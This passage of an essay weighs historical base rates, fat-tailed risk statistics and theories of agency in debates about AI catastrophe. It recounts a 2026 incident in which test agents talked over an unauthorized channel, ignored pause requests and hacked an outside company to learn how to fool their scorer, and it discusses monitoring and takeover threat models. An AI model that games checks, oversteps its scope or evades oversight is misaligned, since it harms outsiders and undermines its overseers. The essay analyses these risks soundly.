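Later starting dates give faster growth with both task sets, as they would if progress had accelerated. But the table does not test for a break, and METR gives no margin of error for the 2024 figures. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. Switching to the larger set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, partly because two old versions of GPT-4 scored lower on it. METR timed people on only five of that set's 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

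The newest models are the hardest to measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent surge in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that the estimate falls from 12 hours to about 7 without the publicly available tasks. It even falls to 9 if the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes are counted as successes, because of how the fitted curve responds to a few failures on easy tasks. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

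There may have been a second acceleration. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the change to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, which would be a change in the process itself. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by the old pace. Only the unreleased models make the trend look steeper. If it is steeper, the gap with earlier forecasts will keep widening, rather than growing just once as it would after a jump.

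Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like a break. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can verify little of this.

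### From capability to harm

Even if both accelerations are real, a break in capability does not by itself change the optimist's base rate, which is a frequency of harm. American cars became much faster and more powerful between the 1920s and the 2010s, yet deaths per mile driven fell by more than 90% because roads, brakes, seat belts and medical care also improved. A pessimist therefore needs evidence that AI's capabilities are growing faster than the precautions around them.

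Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find such flaws by itself. This looks like a break in how fast people find flaws, which is easily confused with a change in how safe software is. Software could become safer, because companies can repair flaws once they know about them, or more dangerous, if attackers find flaws just as quickly and keep them secret. Finding out which has happened would require a count of successful attacks.

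Test scores may also overstate what systems can do outside the tests. The writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real research is far messier than METR's tasks and that the gap between forecasts and actual performance is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* partly supports him. The company's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with success rates ranging from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing certain kinds of code. But the overall rate had been 23 percent seven months earlier, so performance on real work was also rising quickly.

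Incidents are more direct evidence of harm. The Indian Express mentions several high-profile cases of hacking by AI agents in 2026. Telling whether the risk per use has risen would require dividing such incidents by the amount of use, which is growing fast. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents, valued at list prices, rose by 62 percent between September and October. If incidents grew at the same rate as use, the risk per use would stay the same, but total harm would rise.

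The risk can also jump while capability improves smoothly, just as steady progress in rockets suddenly cut the time a weapon took to cross the Atlantic. If an attack requires ten steps in a row and an AI system succeeds at each step half the time, it will complete the attack about once in a thousand attempts. If its success at each step rises to 80 percent, it will complete about 11 percent of attempts, and at 95 percent it will complete about 60 percent. The number of completed attacks could therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply, even if success at each step improved steadily.

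## Fat tails: why a clean record can mislead

A record can mislead even when the process behind it has not changed. If most of the harm comes from events so rare that few records contain one, the years before such an event will look safe. Statisticians say such a process has a fat tail.

### Power laws and missing extremes

Human height has a thin tail. The tallest man on record stood 2.72 metres, only 1.6 times the average, so anyone who measures a thousand people will get close to the true average. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines Americans whose heights have the same average but a fat tail. Nearly 60,000 of them would be as tall as that man and one as tall as the Empire State Building, while 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Someone measuring them in random order would record one tiny person after another, and then a giant who raised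 the average.

Heights in that imaginary country follow a power law. In its simplest form, the Pareto distribution, the chance that an event exceeds size *x* is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x ≥ m,

where *m* is the smallest possible size and α is the tail exponent. Doubling the size divides the chance by 2^α, so a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is greater than 1, the mean is *m* × α/(α − 1). If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the average of a growing sample never settles down.

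Suppose the losses from some activity follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1. The true mean is then 11 times the minimum loss, but half of all losses are less than 1.9 times the minimum, and only 7 percent exceed the mean. More than half of the mean comes from the largest 0.1 percent of losses, and a sample of 50 has a 95 percent chance of containing none of them. The table shows the sample mean that an analyst would typically find (the median over many samples).

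| Losses in the sample | Typical sample mean, in multiples of the minimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 |
| 50 | about 4.5 |
| 1,000 | about 6 |
| 1,000,000 | about 8.4 |
| True mean | 11 |

At each of these sample sizes, about nine samples in ten understate the true mean. The rest contain an enormous loss and overstate it, often by a lot. An analyst with one record will therefore probably conclude the activity is safer than it is.

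### The turkey and the black swan

Nassim Taleb made this kind of error famous in his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. In his example, a farmer feeds a turkey every day for a thousand days, and each meal makes the turkey more confident that people wish it well. The farmer kills it just before Thanksgiving, when its confidence is greatest. The book's title refers to the fact that Europeans believed all swans were white until Dutch sailors saw black ones in Australia in 1697. Taleb uses "black swan" for an event that lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme impact, and seems explainable afterwards.

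People use these examples to make three claims, which call for different responses. The first is that the sample is too small. An analyst may know that losses follow a power law but have too few losses on record to estimate the mean. More data would then help, though slowly.

Another reason a clean record can mislead is that nobody knows which distribution the data come from. The turkey would get the same thousand meals whether the farmer was keeping it as a pet or fattening it. More meals wouldn't help it tell which was true, but knowing why farmers keep turkeys would. The example doesn't show that a good record is a bad sign, since a well-loved dog has the same record.

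"Black swan" can also mean an event that nobody imagined. A forecaster cannot assign a probability to something she has never thought of, though she can leave some probability for surprises in general. People have discussed the AI catastrophe that pessimists fear since at least I. J. Good's article of 1965, so it is not a black swan in this sense. An optimist who relies on past technologies faces the other two problems. The list of those technologies is short, and nobody can tell from it alone how the harms of new technologies are distributed.

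### Has war declined?

Researchers have argued about the same problems in the record of war. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker claimed that many kinds of violence had declined, and he emphasized the absence of war between great powers since 1945, which historians call the Long Peace. In this dispute, the novelty claim is reassuring. Pinker's side argues that the world has changed, and his critics answer with the historical base rate.

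In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) examined 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They estimated a tail exponent of about 0.67, which implies an infinite mean. Because no war can kill more people than exist, they re-estimated the mean with the world's population as an upper limit. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's population, the new estimate was 37 million deaths per conflict, about twice the recorded average.

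They also found that conflicts with at least 5 million deaths had begun 93 years apart on average, with great variation. If such conflicts occurred at random at that rate, there would be about a 52 percent chance of a gap of at least sixty years. A gap that long is therefore almost no evidence that the danger has fallen, though they acknowledge that the data aren't evidence against a fall either.

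In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an earlier essay by Taleb, Pinker says that his book discusses thick tails at length and never claims that a major war has become impossible. He adds that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become more destructive. He regards the Long Peace as a fact about the past that needs explaining, and he doubts that luck explains it. Conquest of territory has almost vanished, conscription and military spending as a share of the economy have fallen, and developed countries no longer plan wars against one another. Such evidence concerns the process that produces wars, so it can justify more confidence than the quiet years alone.

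Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, estimated how much longer the quiet would have to last before the statistics alone could show a change. He used 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and classed the deadliest quarter as large, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths. A large war began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, and every 12.8 years after that. To see whether chance could explain the difference, he kept the year in which each war began and redrew its size at random from all the recorded sizes. In 62 percent of these simulated histories, there was a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1939.

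On this model, the post-war pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend. Even if no large war had occurred after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. Clauset does not conclude that the risk is unchanged, because with so few large wars his test could easily miss a moderate improvement, although he thinks it rules out a dramatic one.

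Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel get a different answer from a different set of wars. In *After the Hemoclysm*, they examine 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 and find strong evidence that wars became much less frequent after 1950. They point out that Clauset's data leave out nineteenth-century wars unless Britain or France recognized both sides as states, so the data contain no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913 and omit the American Civil War. These gaps make the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was.

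They chose 1950 partly on the basis of earlier studies that had searched much of the same history for a turning point, which makes a significant result easier to get. But they also chose it because, they argue, the Korean War taught the superpowers to keep their conflicts limited. The case for a decline is therefore stronger than Clauset's test suggests, at least for conventional war. That case is about how often wars begin, though, and having fewer wars does not limit the size of the next one.

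### From 1 percent of humanity to all of it

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, calculated base rates for all kinds of disasters. He counted events that killed at least 1 percent of the world's population within a decade, a much lower threshold than human extinction. Eleven have occurred since 1500, a rate of about 2 percent a year, and all were wars, famines or epidemics. Above that threshold, the rate of events that killed at least a share *r* of humanity was roughly proportional to 1/*r*, a power law with an exponent of 1. Events that kill at least 10 percent should therefore occur at a tenth of the rate, or 0.2 percent a year, which gives about a 5 percent chance of one in the next 25 years.

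An exponent of 1 makes the unseen part of the tail very important. Events that kill between 10 and 100 percent of humanity would be ten times rarer than those that kill between 1 and 10 percent, but ten times deadlier, so both groups would cause the same number of deaths over the long run.

Extending the line by another factor of ten would give extinction a probability of 0.02 percent a year, or about 2 percent a century. This estimate is unreliable because eleven events are too few to determine the line's slope precisely. With that many events, the standard error of an exponent near 1 is about 0.3, so values from 0.4 to 1.6 would be compatible with the record. Extinction would come about once in 300 years if the exponent were 0.4, and about once in 80,000 years if it were 1.6.

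The line is already wrong for smaller disasters, where there are more events to check it against. It predicts that events killing at least 0.1 percent of humanity happen at a rate of 20 percent a year, but Steinhardt found about 8 percent. He suggests that historians may have missed some smaller disasters, or that the true distribution may be log-normal, which would make very large disasters rarer than a power law implies. The line also conflicts with our species' survival. At the extrapolated rate of one extinction per 5,000 years, *Homo sapiens* should have died out about 60 times in its 300,000 years, so that rate cannot have applied throughout unless people were extraordinarily lucky.

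Killing the last tenth of humanity may require a different process from killing the first. A pathogen that kills most of its hosts has trouble finding new ones. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues find that civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large. Both effects would make extinction rarer than the line implies. But an asteroid big enough to kill nine-tenths of humanity would not have to be much bigger to kill everyone, so an asteroid strike that kills everyone may be almost as likely as one that kills at least nine-tenths.

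Clauset has extrapolated from the wars since 1823 to much larger ones. If the pattern continued, the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths would be 1,339 years. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he says that nobody should treat such figures as predictions. He uses them to show that the pattern cannot have held through all of history, since no war of that size has occurred. None could have before about 1800, when the world's population first reached a billion.

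Steinhardt expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5 percent chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. He bases this estimate on properties that AI shares with the causes of past disasters, such as the ability to copy itself, rather than on the power law. He thinks the clean record of other new technologies should lower the estimate, but not by enough to outweigh those similarities.

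### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman, studying how much people should pay to guard against catastrophic climate change, showed that a fat tail can arise from ignorance alone. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve, which has thin tails, but a forecaster has to estimate the curve's spread from limited data. If the forecaster averages over the possible spreads, the result is Student's *t* distribution, whose fat tails follow a power law.

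He then considered the value of one more unit of consumption in that uncertain future. In a standard economic model, this value is C^(−η), where *C* is consumption and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is 2, a person whose consumption falls to a tenth values an extra dollar 100 times as much, and one whose consumption falls to a hundredth values it 10,000 times as much. As consumption approaches zero, this value rises faster than the probability of such low consumption falls, so the expected value is infinite. Taken literally, the dismal theorem implies that people today should give up almost everything to secure a little more consumption in the future.

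The economist William Nordhaus objected that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. People do not act as if any loss were infinitely bad, since they accept small risks of death for modest sums of money. If there is a limit to how bad a loss can be, the infinity disappears and the answer depends on where one sets the limit. Weitzman recognized this and thought the sensitivity was a reason to distrust precise cost-benefit calculations.

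The theorem does not show that an AI catastrophe is likely. An infinite loss multiplied by a probability of one in a trillion is still an infinite expected loss, so the theorem applies equally to very improbable events. It concerns how much those events should count in a decision, and any rule for such decisions has to be justified separately.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Optimists who give very low probabilities face a more practical difficulty. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg considered claims that some activity has a minuscule chance of causing disaster, such as the safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Let X be the disaster and A the proposition that the safety argument is sound. Then

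P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The safety argument gives only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but one in a thousand arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, and the risk would be one in a thousand if this argument were flawed. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the argument. A more precise calculation would hardly change the total risk, because nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake.

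Expert calculations do fail in this way. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. It did contribute, and the explosion reached 15 megatons.

The same formula applies to an estimate that rests on a clean record. One of the forecasters described earlier began with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and reached 0.002 percent after 500 clean cases. Suppose she allows a 5 percent chance that AI does not belong with those cases, and would put the risk at 1 percent if it doesn't. Her estimate becomes 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.05 percent, which is roughly 26 times as high. Another 500 clean cases would barely reduce it.

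This is a reason to distrust extremely low estimates, but not to replace them with high ones. A flaw in a safety argument does not make the activity dangerous, so someone still has to estimate the risk if the argument is flawed. Doubt can also lower a high estimate. A pessimist's argument might put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent. If there is a 50 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1 percent in that case, the overall estimate is 5.5 percent.

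### How far a fat tail can raise the estimate for AI

A simple model shows how much the shape of the tail matters. Suppose the optimist is right to treat AI as exchangeable with 50 other feared technologies. Each of the 51 is then equally likely to be the most harmful, so AI's chance is 1 in 51. Suppose also that a catastrophe would require at least 100 times as much harm as the worst of the other 50 has done. If harm follows a power law with tail exponent α, the chance that AI causes a catastrophe is 100^(−α)/51.

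With an exponent of 1.1, the chance is about 1 in 8,000. With 0.53, the exponent that Clauset's data on wars imply, it is about 1 in 600. If harm instead followed a thin-tailed exponential distribution, the chance would be less than 1 in 10^40. An optimist who treats catastrophe as practically impossible is therefore making an assumption about the tail that 50 cases cannot establish.

Yet even the fattest of these tails gives a probability below 0.2 percent. A figure above 10 percent, like Hubinger's, therefore requires evidence that AI would cause harm by a different process, rather than as a bad draw from the same distribution as bicycles and bombers. A pessimist has to find that evidence in what AI systems can do and how people would respond.

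## Whether AI is an agent or a tool

Pessimists think AI could cause harm by a different process from earlier technologies, because an AI system can look for its own ways to reach a goal. A bomber does nothing until someone flies it, and a pesticide can't look for ways to reach a farmer's skin. An optimist may answer that AI looks for ways to reach a goal only in a figurative sense, and that it is a tool like any other. Evidence can't settle whether AI is an agent until both sides say what they mean by the word.

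### Two definitions of an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. You can use physics, for example to predict that an alarm clock will fall if you drop it. You can rely on its design, for example to predict that the clock will ring at seven because you set it for seven. Or you can treat the thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett called this method the intentional stance.

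For Dennett, something has beliefs and desires if we can make many reliable predictions about its behaviour by taking the intentional stance. The stance must also let us predict things we couldn't already predict. Saying that a lectern stays in the middle of the room because it wants to be there doesn't meet this requirement, because we already knew it would stay put.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit look at how the system itself works. In *Group Agency* (2011), which argues that organizations can be agents too, they set three conditions. An agent has:

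1. representations, which are states that depict how things are in its surroundings;
2. motivations, which are states that specify how it requires things to be;
3. the capacity to process both and to act when its surroundings don't match what it requires.

Their example is a small robot on a table with some cylinders. When the robot detects a cylinder lying on its side, it moves over and sets the cylinder upright.

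An agent in this sense need not be autonomous, conscious or malicious. A system is autonomous to the extent that it acts without anyone's direction or approval. A dog on a lead has less autonomy than a stray but is just as much an agent, while a wind-up toy runs without supervision and isn't an agent at all. Consciousness means having experiences, and the robot on the table presumably has none. Malice means wanting to do harm, but a fox kills hens because it wants food.

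### A thermostat, a trading program, a guard dog and an AI agent

The table applies both definitions to four cases. The first three columns of answers correspond to List and Pettit's conditions, and the last to Dennett's test.

| Case | Representations | Motivations | Actions | What the intentional stance adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A temperature reading | The temperature someone chose | Switches the heating on or off | Almost nothing |
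| Trading program | Prices or trading volumes | A target, such as selling a block of shares | Places orders | A little |
| Guard dog | What it sees, hears, smells and remembers | Food, safety, its owner's approval | Barks, chases, bites, finds a way round | A great deal |
| Current AI agent | The task, files and results of earlier steps | Completing the task | Plans, writes and runs commands | A great deal |

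A thermostat meets List and Pettit's conditions for agency in a minimal way. If agency required nothing more, AI's agency would not be new, because thermostats would already have it. The difference that matters for risk is how many routes to its goal a system can find. A dog that finds the gate shut will look for a hole in the hedge, but a thermostat has only one way to heat a room and will keep switching on the boiler even when it is broken.

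Trading programs can do great damage without that flexibility. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. Regulators found that a fund had set a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other programs then passed the contracts rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The fund's program had a goal and acted on it, but it could only change how fast it sold.

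A guard dog is an agent, and people have kept guard dogs for thousands of years. Its owner trains it but doesn't choose each thing it does. If it bites the postman, the owner is usually liable. So even if agency is new in machines, people have dealt with it before, and calling something an agent doesn't excuse the person in charge of it.

A current AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes a command, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model uses to produce its next command. The agent can therefore try one approach, detect that it failed and try another. This is closer to the dog's behavior than to the thermostat's, although how well AI agents do it varies greatly from task to task.

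### Butler, Ellul, Winner and Wiener

Writers have claimed for more than 150 years that technology acts on its own. If they were making the same claim as today's pessimists, an optimist could add their warnings to the list of failed alarms. Whether the claims are the same depends on whether the earlier writers thought the machines themselves were out of control, or the people and institutions around them.

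In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called *Darwin among the Machines* in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Half in jest, he argued that machines were evolving like species and that humans would become to them what horses and dogs are to humans. He called for war on all machines. In his letter, machines come to dominate through human choices rather than by acting against their makers. People keep building better machines, and more and more people spend their lives tending them.

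The French sociologist Jacques Ellul wrote mainly about a human system running out of control, rather than about machines. In a 1954 book, translated as *The Technological Society*, he used the word "technique" for all the methods that people adopt for their efficiency, in advertising and administration as much as in factories. He thought that once one method is measurably better than the rest, nobody is really free to refuse it.

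The American political theorist Langdon Winner examined this tradition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He described "reverse adaptation," in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. For example, an electricity company with spare power stations might urge its customers to use more electricity. Winner read *Frankenstein* as the story of a man who makes something powerful and then refuses to look after it. He too thought the problem lay with people and institutions.

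In a 1960 article in *Science*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener was concerned with the machine itself. He discussed a draughts program that had learned to beat Arthur Samuel, the engineer who wrote it. Wiener warned that a machine may act too fast for anyone to intervene, so its operators had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they want. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine "does not possess a will." He argued that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's intentions or follow from them.

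Only Wiener's warning is clearly an earlier version of the present claim, and it has not failed. He warned of what could happen if people gave fast, capable machines the wrong purpose, and he set no date. Butler expected machines to gain supremacy, and they have not, but he had a different mechanism in mind, so his letter counts only in part. Ellul and Winner made claims about society that could be right or wrong even if no machine ever acted against its operator's wishes. An optimist can therefore count at most one partial failure among these four. But they are hardly a fair sample, and a full count would have to include the newspapers that called the first electronic computers a monster.

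This history still gives the optimist some support, because talk of machines taking over has often turned out to describe choices that people made. The same may be true of some of today's talk about AI.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool that people "can and should remain in control of," and they reject the view that it is a separate species. They describe the feared sequence in two steps, in which AI first turns greater capability into power, meaning the ability to change its surroundings, and people then lose control of it. They think pessimists give up too early on preventing the first step, and so rely on making very powerful systems share human aims. They would rather keep capable systems from gaining that much power.

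Most of the methods they propose come from ordinary engineering. Operators can monitor a system, limit its access to what its task requires, make its actions reversible and install devices that halt it when it passes a limit. After the Flash Crash, for instance, regulators introduced new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a badly behaved system would remain in use. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. They call even deception by AI "a mere engineering problem", because developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. They expect agents trained to maximize a single score over a long period to be more ineffective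 than dangerous in the real world. They present these views as the median outcome rather than a certainty, and they exclude military AI.

Olivia Helen S. replied in 2026 with *AI is Not Normal Technology*. She accepts that AI may spread slowly, but says slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about AI itself. She also objects to arguing from the many past predictions of upheaval that proved wrong, because taken to its limit, that reasoning would imply that no change can ever be greater than those before it.

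She mainly argues that earlier technologies gave people better tools for acting on the world, whereas AI itself acts on the world after a brief instruction. She grants that AI may lack agency "in some sense," but considers it dangerous anyway because people will give it goals and it will choose the means. On control, she points out that armed forces already use AI and that competing companies have reason to press on with models that make errors, and she adds that a single failure could be enough.

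*AI is Not Normal Technology* overstates the novelty, since a thermostat also acts on the world. AI agents differ in the range of means they can find. The point about a single failure matters only if one failure could be catastrophic, which the two sides dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also has a weakness, because it depends on bad behaviour showing up in tests that are themselves harmless.

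### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents behaved and published their report as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

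Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used that way. OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues report that between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized channel, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited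 amount of private data.

The agents divided up the work. One took over the notes of another that had less computing time left, then sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments to get information for the others, even though this would almost certainly make them fail their own task. But OpenAI also describes agents that got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

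According to Wijk and colleagues, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that the agents were looking for the test's answers and had no malicious intent. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents wanted to pass the test, but found that they had worked out how to generate the answers within hours, before the attack began. The agents had also concluded from a published paper about the test that the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw.

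The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 appeared to join at least partly for information about the scorer or access to it, 89 for solutions or other agents' records, and 21 to help other agents. An AI system sorted these reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check its work closely.

The agents were wrong about the scorer, which checked only the answer. Someone who knew how the scorer worked would have expected them to submit their answers and stop. To predict what they did instead, you have to attribute a false belief to them, so the incident is good evidence of agency by Dennett's test. A sceptic may say that a program can follow a mistaken assumption in its data without believing anything. Dennett would answer that believing something involves no more than this kind of predictable pattern.

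Many agents also wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and then carried on. A few refused to take part. In one exchange, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent did so.

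These findings have limits. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the transcripts, and could not rule out that it misled them. They had no access to the research model. OpenAI chose the dates they covered and could remove confidential details from the report. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation.

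As far as either report shows, the models stayed on OpenAI's own machines throughout and sent commands to other companies' computers from there. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who notes that the public evidence doesn't rule out that the agents copied a model out of the company, though he doubts they did. If they didn't, OpenAI could still switch the model off.

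### Rogue agents or a careless company

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that AI agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed." Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, went further in a personal essay that Platformer quotes. To her the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. That percentage is an impression, since nobody can measure how close the incident came to something that has never happened. Cotra expects that within about six months agents will be able to establish a lasting hidden presence inside an AI company, and thinks they could then recruit more capable models. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, was struck most by how well the agents cooperated.

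Other people saw a badly run test. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) quoted the security specialist Dan Guido, who called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off." Klonick, writing before the August reports came out, argued that OpenAI had described its own lapse in a way that advertised its product, and that stories about unstoppable machines lead legislators to the wrong remedies. A law requiring a kill switch, for example, would not address a company that disables its own safeguards. She preferred mandatory incident reports, independent audits and liability for harm to outsiders.

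Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says that basic engineering practice could have prevented the incident. She thinks the company finds it convenient to attribute autonomy or intent to its models "where it doesn't exist," because this excuses the company and makes the models look powerful.

The August reports support much of this criticism. OpenAI had not applied the protections it uses in its public products. When it later repeated the test with the public version's setup, the model tried to compromise infrastructure less than a hundredth as often. OpenAI's systems for monitoring the agents' reasoning were also not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that they would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

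However, an alert might not have been enough. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July never learned how significant this was. They fixed that problem, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

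The two accounts are compatible, because one concerns what the agents did and the other who was responsible. If an owner leaves the gate open and his guard dog bites someone, the owner is at fault even though the dog did the biting. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI itself concluded that the failure was as much one of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend) as of security.

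The accounts conflict only where Khlaaf denies that the models have autonomy or intent. The transcripts are strong evidence against her if she means that the agents weren't choosing means to an end, but nothing in the incident shows that she is wrong if she means that they lack conscious purpose or moral responsibility. Klonick's statement that someone had "left the door open" is also only partly right if OpenAI's account is correct, because the company had tested the barrier and the agents got past it by combining previously unknown flaws. The METR investigators did not check this account.

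The incident fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's risks arise mainly once people deploy it. The model was still in testing, and the test harmed an outside company. The agents were effective enough to be dangerous, although their efforts gained them nothing on the test. But the repairs are the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, including stricter isolation, constant monitoring and clear authority to stop a run. It is still unclear whether such measures will hold against more capable agents, and the question isn't limited to OpenAI. Platformer mentions a study by Britain's AI Security Institute in which every model tried to cheat at least some of the time.

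### The part of the novelty claim that the incident supports

The incident supports the claim that AI can be an agent, and that this affects how harm occurs. Suppose a fence has 1,000 panels and one of them is loose. A branch that falls against a random panel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through. A dog that pushes each panel in turn will eventually get through, and 700 dogs that shared what they found would need to try only one or two panels each. The safety record of technologies that behave like the branch is a poor guide to how well the same fence would hold the dogs. Agency is therefore a relevant difference by the test of the car without brakes, at least when a barrier has to contain a hazard.

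The incident is weaker evidence that AI acts on goals of its own. The agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set, and the company found that its training had rewarded similar cheating and probably encouraged unauthorized communication. Samuel would have said that the agents' intentions came from the people who built them. But the victim was still harmed, and Wiener had warned about this.

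The agents also did not always try to stay in operation, as they should have according to the usual argument for AI catastrophe. Many volunteered for experiments that could end their runs. But they passed their notes on to others, so the work continued after individual agents had stopped. An operator who wanted to end the work would have had to stop the whole group.

Past experience with technology remains more useful for judging the later steps, such as whether people notice a problem and can still stop it. In this case they could, though not quickly. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, and OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on July 19.

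## Self-copying: pathogens, invasive species and computer worms

OpenAI could stop its agents because, as far as anyone has shown, the models behind them never left its own machines. To judge how hard it would be to stop an AI system that had copied itself elsewhere, we need to look at things that make more of themselves, unlike bombers and pesticides. People have long experience of trying to contain such things, including viruses, rabbits and computer worms.

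### Why introductions often die out

Epidemiologists measure how well something spreads by its reproduction number, R, the average number of new copies that each copy produces. If each person with flu infects 1.5 others on average, R is 1.5. When R is below 1, every outbreak dies out. At 0.9, for example, an outbreak that starts with one case reaches a total of ten on average, counting the first. When R is above 1, an outbreak can grow exponentially, but it may still die out early by chance.

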